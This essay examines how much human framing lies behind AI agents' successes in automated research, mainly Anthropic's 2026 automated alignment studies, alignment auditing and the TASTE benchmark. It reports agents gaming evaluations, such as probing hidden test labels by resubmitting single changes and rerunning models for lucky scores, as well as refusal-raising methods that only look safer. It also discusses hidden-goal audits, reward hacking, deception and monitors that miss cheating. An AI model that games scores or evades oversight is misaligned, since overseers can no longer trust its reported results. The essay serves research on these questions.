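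AI judges considered 194 of 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of all experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The models' ideas also tended to be similar. For one paper, the four larger models wrote down the same check first in all eight of their attempts.

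They were worse at recognizing their best ideas. In 38% of cases, the experiment a model ranked first was the one the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it wrote first was the most valued about as often, so the ranking may have added nothing. The models knew that every experiment would run, which gave them little reason to rank carefully. Researchers were not tested for comparison, and they might also struggle to pick the best of their own five ideas.

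### Leaving the question to the AI

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further by not supplying a paper. An agent wrote its own list of questions, chose one, ran the study on a laptop and wrote it up. A second model criticized the agent's five best questions, a third reviewed the draft, and no person advised on the research. Fujimura still set the general area in one or two sentences, and changed those sentences several times over 13 development runs.

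| Runs | Area in the instructions | Subjects the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A probability problem about shared birthdays |
| 2–3 | Computer science | Computer caches; tracking on local government websites |
| 4–5 | Computer science, with problems of the "AI era" welcome | Editing tools for coding agents; software that makes models produce structured output |
| 6–8 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI researchers | How carefully AI agents check results; errors in published benchmark scores; reuse of training records |
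| 9–10 | Computer science, for people working in the field | Document retrieval; caches again |
| 11–13 | Problems in society, using open data | Chemicals in drinking water; disease monitoring in wastewater; translation of weather warnings |

The largest shift came between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model. For run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested problems in society that the agent could study with open data. The number of candidate questions about society rose from 0 to 14 out of 15. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, and the model changed between some runs, so these were not controlled experiments. But a shift this large is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the new questions closely matched the new wording.

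Run 10 also suggests that an agent can take hints from text that wasn't meant to give any. Seven of the run's 15 questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions limited the agent's storage and computing time, and Fujimura suspects that it took its topics from those limits.

Fujimura then fixed the instructions and reported five more runs. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each finished paper twice and scored it out of 10.

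| Run | Question | Answer | Gemini | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Can yearly satellite data reveal changes in tree cover? | The corrections it tested gave no consistent improvement | 5, 5 | 4, 3 |
| 15 | How much do published forecasts tell us about several places getting hot at once? | Little from separate forecasts for each place; much more with one extra statistic | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| 16 | Which places should a survey revisit to track crop diversity in Switzerland? | Revisiting the same places beat choosing new ones, but assuming no change was better still | 6, 5 | 4, 5 |
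| 17 | Which training examples help a map show small wetlands? | One method found more in the main test, but not reliably elsewhere | 6, 5 | 5, 4 |
| 18 | Do satellite data help match wetlands with similar water levels over the year? | The study did not establish a benefit | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting with lower standards than a main conference. Muse recommended rejection in two of its ten reviews. Both gave low marks for novelty, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. A human evaluation is planned but has not been done. Fujimura also departed from the registered plan. Run 14 was originally a pilot, but after seeing the results of the next three runs, Fujimura counted it and skipped the last planned run.

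These agents had more freedom than any of the others, but Fujimura had still largely decided what kind of question they would find. Their instructions ran to about 7,300 words, with another 2,400 on how to find a question. They had to start from technologies that had become possible since about 2024, look for uses outside computer science, write at least 12 questions and check each for common faults. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, probably in part because few recent technologies met all the requirements.

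### Why open tasks are harder to grade

A fixed score makes grading easy because someone has already settled what counts as a better answer. Jaffe and Sherburn used scored tasks, so they could test 20 models, running each six times on nearly every task. Kirgis and colleagues needed graders who knew the question thoroughly and could spend days on a review, so they managed only two papers.

Experts also disagree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Judging an idea before anyone has tried it may be harder still. Kanke cites work by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but this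 advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

AI judges are much cheaper than experts, but a tester has to check their accuracy. Gemini's scores for Fujimura's five papers were on average 1.3 points higher than Muse's, and without human grades a tester can't tell which judge was more accurate.

An open task can also make it unclear whether an agent has failed. The alarm agent abandoned its goal and argued instead that the goal was impossible. Researchers sometimes do this for good reasons, and a well-supported negative result would have been worth publishing. The grader had to judge whether the evidence justified the change, and decided it did not. On a task with a fixed score, an agent that changed its goal would just have scored badly.

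Testers can make grading more reliable by restoring some of the framing. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists' conditions give the judge something definite to check, but they also show the agent what a successful paper looks like. Keeping the conditions secret could cause good work to fail for missing unstated requirements, as happened with the hidden tests in SWE-bench. Fujimura's agents had to discard questions whose answers nobody could check against public data, which made their results easier to verify but excluded many questions that might have mattered more.

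Hiding the score, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, avoids part of this problem. The tester can still grade every attempt exactly, while the model has to decide what to aim for. But the task description has to include enough information for a good researcher to work out roughly what the score rewards, or the result will depend on luck.

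## What people supplied in automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is research by AI systems on how to make AI systems behave as intended. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic researchers gave Claude agents alignment problems with a visible score, and in both studies the agents' best methods scored far higher than those of the human researchers they were compared with. But the people running the studies had already made many decisions about all five components of framing before the agents started.

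### Weak-to-strong supervision

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. This will stop working well if models start to do things that people can't judge, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a way to study this problem before such models existed. In their setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the place of the human and a larger model takes the place of the superhuman AI. They tested how much the larger model could learn from the smaller one's flawed labels.

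The experiment produces three scores on the same test. The researchers train the small model, or teacher, on correct answers and record its score, S_weak. The teacher then labels new examples, mistakes included, and the large model trains on those labels and scores S_student. Finally, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers and scores S_ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

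PGR = (S_student − S_weak) / (S_ceiling − S_weak).

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat responses. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

On ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Rewarding the student for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for judging chat responses. Later attempts to improve the methods had limited success. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one of the changes it tested.

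### What the April agents received

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in April 2026. Two of them first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for judging chat responses, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

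| Component | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Choice of question | Weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem with published methods to improve on |
| Wording | The goal of raising the PGR |
| Representation | A choice between two responses, a fixed pair of models and fixed datasets |
| Help | Code for training and running models, working versions of the earlier methods, a shared forum, storage for code, and a short research direction for each agent |
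| Measure of success | The PGR on a test with hidden labels, available from a server as often as the agents wanted |

Several of these choices took research judgment. Wen and colleagues picked a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. With slower models, the agents would have had time to test far fewer ideas. The researchers also removed patterns in the data that would have let a model guess the labels without learning the task. They chose the problem partly because it suited the agents. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single, objective measure of success.

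Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, called proposing research directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". That leaves out nearly everything in the table, as well as what was probably the largest human contribution. In 2023, Burns and colleagues turned a vague worry about supervising machines cleverer than people into a number that a computer can calculate in a few hours, and the agents started from that number.

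### One of the agents' methods

The agents still had a lot to find. One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two responses, A or B, is better. Repeat the question in several wordings and with the responses in both orders. The average answer gives an initial opinion, and the variation shows how stable that opinion is.
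2. Estimate how often the teacher is right about examples of this kind, using its confidence, the strong model's opinion, the stability of that opinion and whether the two models agree. No correct labels are available, so the method looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
3. Combine the two sources with Bayes' rule to get a new probability that A is better.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, use its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

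The third step does most of the correcting. Let π be the strong model's initial probability that A is better. Let t be the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and f the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher has picked A, the new probability that A is better is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the strong model leans towards B, so π is 0.3. If the teacher is unreliable on such examples, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the result is 0.39, and the student learns that B is probably better despite the teacher's label. If the teacher is reliable, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the result is 0.79, which agrees with the teacher's label.

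People had narrowed the search for this method considerably, though they had not supplied the method itself. Its ingredients were already known. Burns and colleagues had pointed out that a weak model's mistakes depend on the example, and had listed modeling label errors among the common approaches to unreliable data. The agents also had working code for unsupervised elicitation, which relies on the strong model's own opinions. One of the assigned directions, which Clark quotes, was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". This describes the method fairly well, though the method may have come from an agent with a different direction. The agents added a rule for combining the weak model's labels with the strong model's opinions, chose clues to the weak model's reliability, and ran the experiments needed to make the method work.

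### Directions, detailed ideas and fixed workflows

Wen and colleagues also varied the framing. They gave each of the nine agents in one team a different short, vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. A second team had no directions. According to Anthropic, the team without directions finished at almost three times the human baseline, which puts it somewhat below 0.7. The team with directions improved faster and reached 0.97.

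Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. A direction as vague as "use interpretability tools" gives very little information about what will work, so it probably would not have helped a single agent much. The nine directions seem to have helped because they differed from one another, which kept the team from running similar experiments.

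More detailed guidance made the results worse. In one variation, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. These ideas also clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. An agent committed to an idea that didn't work wasted computing time on it, when it would otherwise have switched to something else after the first bad results.

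The agents also did worse when Wen and colleagues made them follow a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check, train the model in full and analyze the results. Under this workflow, agents went on to full training even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents without a workflow first tested the assumption with a small experiment, as an experienced researcher would.

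So more structure does not always help, because it can take away decisions that a solver would make better after seeing some results. But the evidence for this is fairly thin. The comparison of directions used only one team in each condition, and the findings about detailed ideas and workflows come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. And because Claude wrote the detailed ideas, their failure does not show that detailed advice from experts would hurt.

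### How far the April methods carried over

The agents could send their predictions to the scoring server without limit, so some of the 0.97 may be luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to choose among methods. So they tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

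These results on mathematics and code also allow the fairest comparison with people in the April study, because both sides' methods were tested on data that the agents had not spent five days optimizing for. The agents' best method scored about twice the human baseline on code, which is good evidence that the agents found something better than the tuned versions of four published methods. The chat scores of 0.23 and 0.97 don't measure the relative research ability of people and agents, because the two authors were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the authors' code. The agents also had 800 hours, while two people have at most 336 hours between them in seven days. How well two researchers would have done with the same freedom and 800 hours is unknown.

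A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They identify it as the label-correcting method described above, which had scored 0.78, so the trial didn't test the best method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the winning method's effect had vanished, and Anthropic's announcement also calls the tested method the most effective. Wen and colleagues think it failed because Sonnet's initial predictions about the responses were too uncertain. When π is 0.5 in the formula, the strong model's prediction drops out and only the teacher's label counts. The trial shows that a high PGR on two small models doesn't guarantee a gain at production scale, but one trial of one method can't show that the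 agents' ideas don't work at that scale.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader set of problems, which was to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and testing each one with about half an hour of training on a single processor. They were not allowed to have the small model copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

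Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
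| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
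| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

People chose the failures, and existing public benchmarks defined them. Chen and colleagues also chose which small model to use for each failure. They required the model to score below 0.9 on every benchmark, to leave room for improvement, and above 0.05, because a model near zero might lack the ability to behave well at all. The 0.05 minimum helped the agents by screening out problems that training might not be able to fix.

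Each agent's briefing defined the behavior, named the benchmarks, gave the model's current scores and added a one-line hint for each benchmark. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer "using only what the passage states". This describes the desired behavior but does not say how to train the model to do it, so it gives away little. The agents got more specific help from other AI agents, which searched the literature and wrote up earlier methods as step-by-step recipes. People had supplied the published research but did not pick out the relevant papers.

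The measure of success probably helped most. Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards its score, which was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero, so agents had to look for methods that worked on every benchmark.

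Chen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by scoring one team on a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents found a general fix only when the scoring required one.

People also had to foresee what a bad solution would look like. In a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, since refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the rule, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring model, which was less useful.

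### Withheld tests and larger models

The August methods generalized better than the April ones. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure on Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior.

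Anthropic overstated the result when it announced that the agents had found these fixes without degrading the models' capabilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the test was small and only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points led to rejection. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a revised version of the report, says more accurately that the methods "largely" preserve capability. The new title also narrows the claim, since a well-characterized failure is one that somebody has already noticed, defined and found a way to measure.

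In both the April and August studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

### Human proposals and Claude's proposals

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and submitted 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures. The study team then wrote the code and ran the tests. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures.

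In its announcement, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs and six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But this compares the best of more than 150 attempts in each run with an average human attempt. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

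The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals, while the agents learned from every result. Chen and colleagues therefore say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal. A team that tries 150 methods in 48 hours tries about 20 in that time, so the best human's untested idea was often as good as anything the agents found in their first several attempts.

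In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from a different human proposal, and told the agents to implement the proposal faithfully before trying to improve it. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own starting point. Claude did the coding and testing in both groups, with the same limits, so the main difference was where the first idea came from. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents' large advantage in the headline results came mostly from being able to test and revise, not from better starting ideas.

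A detailed proposal from an experienced researcher gave these agents almost no help as a hint, perhaps because they already had most of what it contained. The researchers and the agents had read the same survey of published methods. On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method shared a central idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment does not show human ideas to be useless, because the survey was full of them.

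This result seems to conflict with the April finding that different directions helped. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each of a team's five agents a different human proposal for preventing jailbreaks. These teams started with a wider range of approaches but lost this advantage within about 20 methods, and teams with no proposals finished slightly ahead. The researchers ran each kind of team seven times, so this is stronger evidence than the single pair of teams in April. But the human proposals were detailed, while the April directions were a few words long, and the August agents could choose among many approaches in the survey. Vague directions might still help a team that has no survey.

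### Building on one published technique

The agents' methods closely followed published research. For sycophancy, 98% of them built on one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Earlier research therefore supplied the general approach to sycophancy, and the agents worked on improving it.

The improvements mattered, however. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. When the agents could also train the model to match the full set of probabilities behind its better answers, the best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, it closed 26.4%. The winning method first adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to imitate the adjusted version.

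AI judges rated the human researchers' idea no more original than the agents' winning sycophancy method, giving it 36 out of 100 for novelty against the agents' 39. When the agents had to propose something more novel, their score rose to 64. The resulting method did better on the sycophancy benchmarks but worse in the Petri audit, so the published technique may have been popular for good reason.

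### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training examples but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

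This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, because the method worked on a model close to the frontier. But the 65% and 72% scores are not directly comparable. Sonnet spent the whole run raising its score on the audit, while Anthropic's production training had to deal with many problems that the audit does not cover. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure has the same weakness. Someone had to choose the ten failures before Sonnet could start, and Chen and colleagues note that the result covers only those ten and does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

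## Does success on framed problems show ability at alignment research?

The two Anthropic studies show that Claude agents can find good solutions to some alignment problems once people have set the problems up. A skeptic could accept every result in them and still doubt that AI can do alignment research, for these reasons:

1. The tests supply the question, the measure of success and a starting point.
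2. In alignment research, producing those things is much of the difficulty.
3. Success on the tests is therefore evidence of ability only at the rest of the work.
4. AI has not shown comparable ability at the part that people supplied.

It would follow that these successes do not show that AI can do alignment research unaided.

Hardly anyone disputes that people contributed a great deal to these results. Anthropic wrote that the April result was "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their August results to tasks that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The skeptic's claim is weakest when it comes to starting ideas, because the August agents did as well with their own as with a researcher's.

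### A field without a score

Someone trying to speed up AI software can measure whether it runs faster. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complained that alignment researchers have nothing similar: "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". He thinks this makes it hard for newcomers to know what to work on and leaves the field following the opinions of a few leading figures.

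Marks, who works at Anthropic, proposed a remedy for alignment auditing, the part of the field in which researchers examine a model for hidden goals or bad behavior. Researchers first train a model to have a hidden flaw. An AI agent then investigates the model many times, with and without a new tool, and the tool counts as progress if the agent finds the flaw more often with it. Marks suggested that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of flawed models. At the time, he thought only one existing model was good enough for open-ended audits.

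Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments under Marks's post. Ngo argued that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. For example, predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. He also thought that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of optimizing "proxies that someone else has designed".

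Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. He granted that researchers may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have the insight, and that a change of concepts could make a chosen problem irrelevant. But he thought that a good concrete problem, stated in advance, can guide a field. He took Ngo's argument as an objection to proposing concrete problems at all, and saw no reason in it to think that a problem is worse because its solutions can be measured. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none.

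Ngo and Marks disagree about whether auditing should have a metric of this kind, but both think a good one is hard to find. Marks said his had taken deep thought and several technical advances. He estimated that building the one good test model took 8 to 12 person-months, though he could probably make another in 1.5 to 3. The April agents' 800 hours come to about five person-months. Two other commenters also saw the test models as the main difficulty. Fabien Roger called building them the hard and most important part, and Ryan Greenblatt worried that they would differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that concern him most.

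Marks also describes how someone who sets up an audit can give away the answer. Almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and testing it is relatively easy. For example, a researcher who knows that one of the test models learned to sabotage its successor's training may accidentally write instructions that nudge the agent towards looking for sabotage. The agent will then get credit for the hardest step.

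Even an established measure can be difficult to use safely. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their April tests hard to cheat, but the agents cheated in ways that none of them had predicted. One way was to change only one test answer and resubmit, because if the score rose, the new answer was correct.

Setting up the problem is a large part of the difficulty in at least some alignment research. Nobody has measured how large, and it varies with the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, thinks much of the field resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people can do little to check an idea except think about it. Familiar failures such as sycophancy already have benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have none because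 it is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents then have no score to improve, even if the failure could become dangerous in a more capable model.

### Dividing the work

In both studies, Anthropic's researchers reply that AI may not need to supply the questions and the scores if people can. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on outcome-gradable problems, where an agreed measure can score solutions automatically. They think designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. An agent's model calls cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers.

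According to this reply, the tests show ability at only part of the work, but that part is very useful by itself. In response to the complaint that AI lacks research taste, Anthropic suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate", because agents that can run many cheap experiments may find what a researcher with excellent judgment would have chosen. Wen and colleagues add that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or only diversity.

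The August study supports the number of attempts more than their diversity as an explanation for the agents' improving scores. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and found that variety stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept improving. A typical run scored about 150 methods. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, 150 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

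But making many attempts can replace taste only when there is a reliable way to recognize the successes. Suppose a reviewer approves every method that works, but also 5% of those that don't. Out of 150 attempts with a 1% chance each, the reviewer will approve on average 1.5 methods that work and 7.4 that don't, so about five in six of the approved methods will be useless. A good benchmark with hidden test questions can make such errors rare. Keeping them rare is much harder when the attempts are conceptual arguments or proposed benchmarks, because choosing a benchmark means deciding what to measure.

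Anthropic's researchers hope that automation will eventually help with this too. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train models on tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a research project. Carlsmith similarly expects automating empirical research to help a great deal with automating the rest. Success on framed problems could then lead to ability on unframed ones, but someone would still have to check whether the training had worked.

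### When people are poor judges

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute question whether people can reliably do their share of automated alignment research. They argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents never attempt sabotage.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it well even if they can't say how. Deciding what an experiment on a deliberately flawed model implies about a more advanced one is much harder to supervise. They also count among these tasks choosing research directions and combining many results into an overall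 estimate of whether a model is safe.

They give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but that all share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper alone would double those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If they overlap so much that they amount to one piece of evidence, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. A reviewer who wrongly treats them as independent would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.1%, when it is about 33%. This can happen even if every paper reports its own results correctly.

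Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make such mistakes too, but they expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Later work exposes errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment a company could release a dangerous model before anyone discovered the mistake.

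This is a good reason for caution, but it is mostly a prediction about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. In the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had only rerun the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The count excludes any cheating their monitor missed. Chen and colleagues cite the argument of Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to work on failures that have benchmarks, where a score decides whether a fix works. That reduces the dependence on human judgment, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

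The division of labor is therefore a sensible plan for problems whose solutions people can score well, but a high score is direct evidence only about the work the agents did. On Simon's view of problem finding, a high score should also raise confidence in their ability to do the rest.

### Choosing between research proposals

Clark wrote in April that the real question was when machines could propose their own research directions effectively. Doing this well includes telling good proposals from bad ones, and Baig and colleagues set out to measure that ability with TASTE.

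Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which people spend four months on AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked backwards to questions that might have motivated it. They discarded questions that were too vague, missed the proposal's real motivation or gave away its key insights, and wrote some questions of their own. Claude then wrote new proposals for the resulting 45 questions, and three per question were kept for the test.

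Ten safety researchers scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. TASTE therefore uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

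Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, at 60%. The rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Newer models were not consistently better. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, while the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56%.

| Pairs | Other researchers | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| 74 where the proposals answer different questions | 76% | 69% with the questions shown, 61% without |
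| 18 where the proposals answer the same question | 82% | 31% with the question shown, 47% without |
| 52 left after removing the four most repeated proposals | about 70% | 62% |

The size of the gap is uncertain. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, and without the four most repeated ones, the gap falls from 17 points to about 8.

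The results for pairs of proposals that answer the same question are the most relevant to framing. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but their explanations suggested that this drove 42% of their choices on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points, from about 29% to 47%. That is still no better than guessing, and 18 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase suggests that a question can distort a model's judgment of which research is worth doing. Tests that reward answering the question as asked would not reveal this weakness.

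TASTE also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of the disagreements they examined, one researcher had misread the proposal. A model could lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. So the test is good evidence that these models were worse than researchers at predicting other researchers' judgments, but weaker evidence that the models' own judgments were worse.

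### Writing proposals

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small test of whether AI could write proposals as well as judge them. They had an AI system write 40 proposals for keeping advanced AI safe even in adversarial conditions. They picked two, made minor edits to the style and entered them in the Fellows Program's selection process without saying who had written them. One came last and the other 37th of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written either.

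Coming 37th is a better result than it sounds, because the competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. But people had chosen the best two of 40, so the result partly reflects their taste. Two proposals are also too few to show much about how good AI proposals are in general.

TASTE covers models released up to July 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was already more efficient than the best human experts, though people had chosen the problems and supplied the scores. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on TASTE, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on proposals for different questions. The evidence from models up to mid-2026 supports the skeptic's claim that AI is worse at setting up alignment problems than at solving them, but of the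 four premises, this is the one better models are most likely to overturn.

### Junior researchers are given problems too

Many human researchers also start with problems that someone else has chosen. In the Fellows Program, full-time researchers pitch projects in proposals of about 700 words, and one or two fellows carry out each project. Both of Anthropic's studies of automated research, and TASTE itself, came at least partly from this program. The fellows are doing alignment research even though someone else chose their problems, so an agent that does the same work should count as doing research too.

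But the agents in Anthropic's studies also had a score to guide them. A fellow who starts from a 700-word proposal usually has no score and has to decide what result would be convincing and how to interpret a failed experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score either, and they handled these decisions badly.

When a fellow does well on an assigned project, a mentor can reasonably hope that they will later choose good projects of their own, because many senior researchers began this way. That is far from certain even for people, since Csikszentmihalyi thought that few students ever find an important new problem. An agent's success on an assigned problem does not yet support the same hope, because AI models have no comparable record of moving from assigned problems to good ones of their own.

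The comparison with junior researchers therefore shows that solving assigned problems is research, but not that AI can do alignment research unaided, since fellows rely on mentors to choose directions and judge results. Agents could take over much of the fellows' work long before they could replace the mentors, who would then have far more results to judge. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers under this kind of pressure will catch even fewer mistakes.
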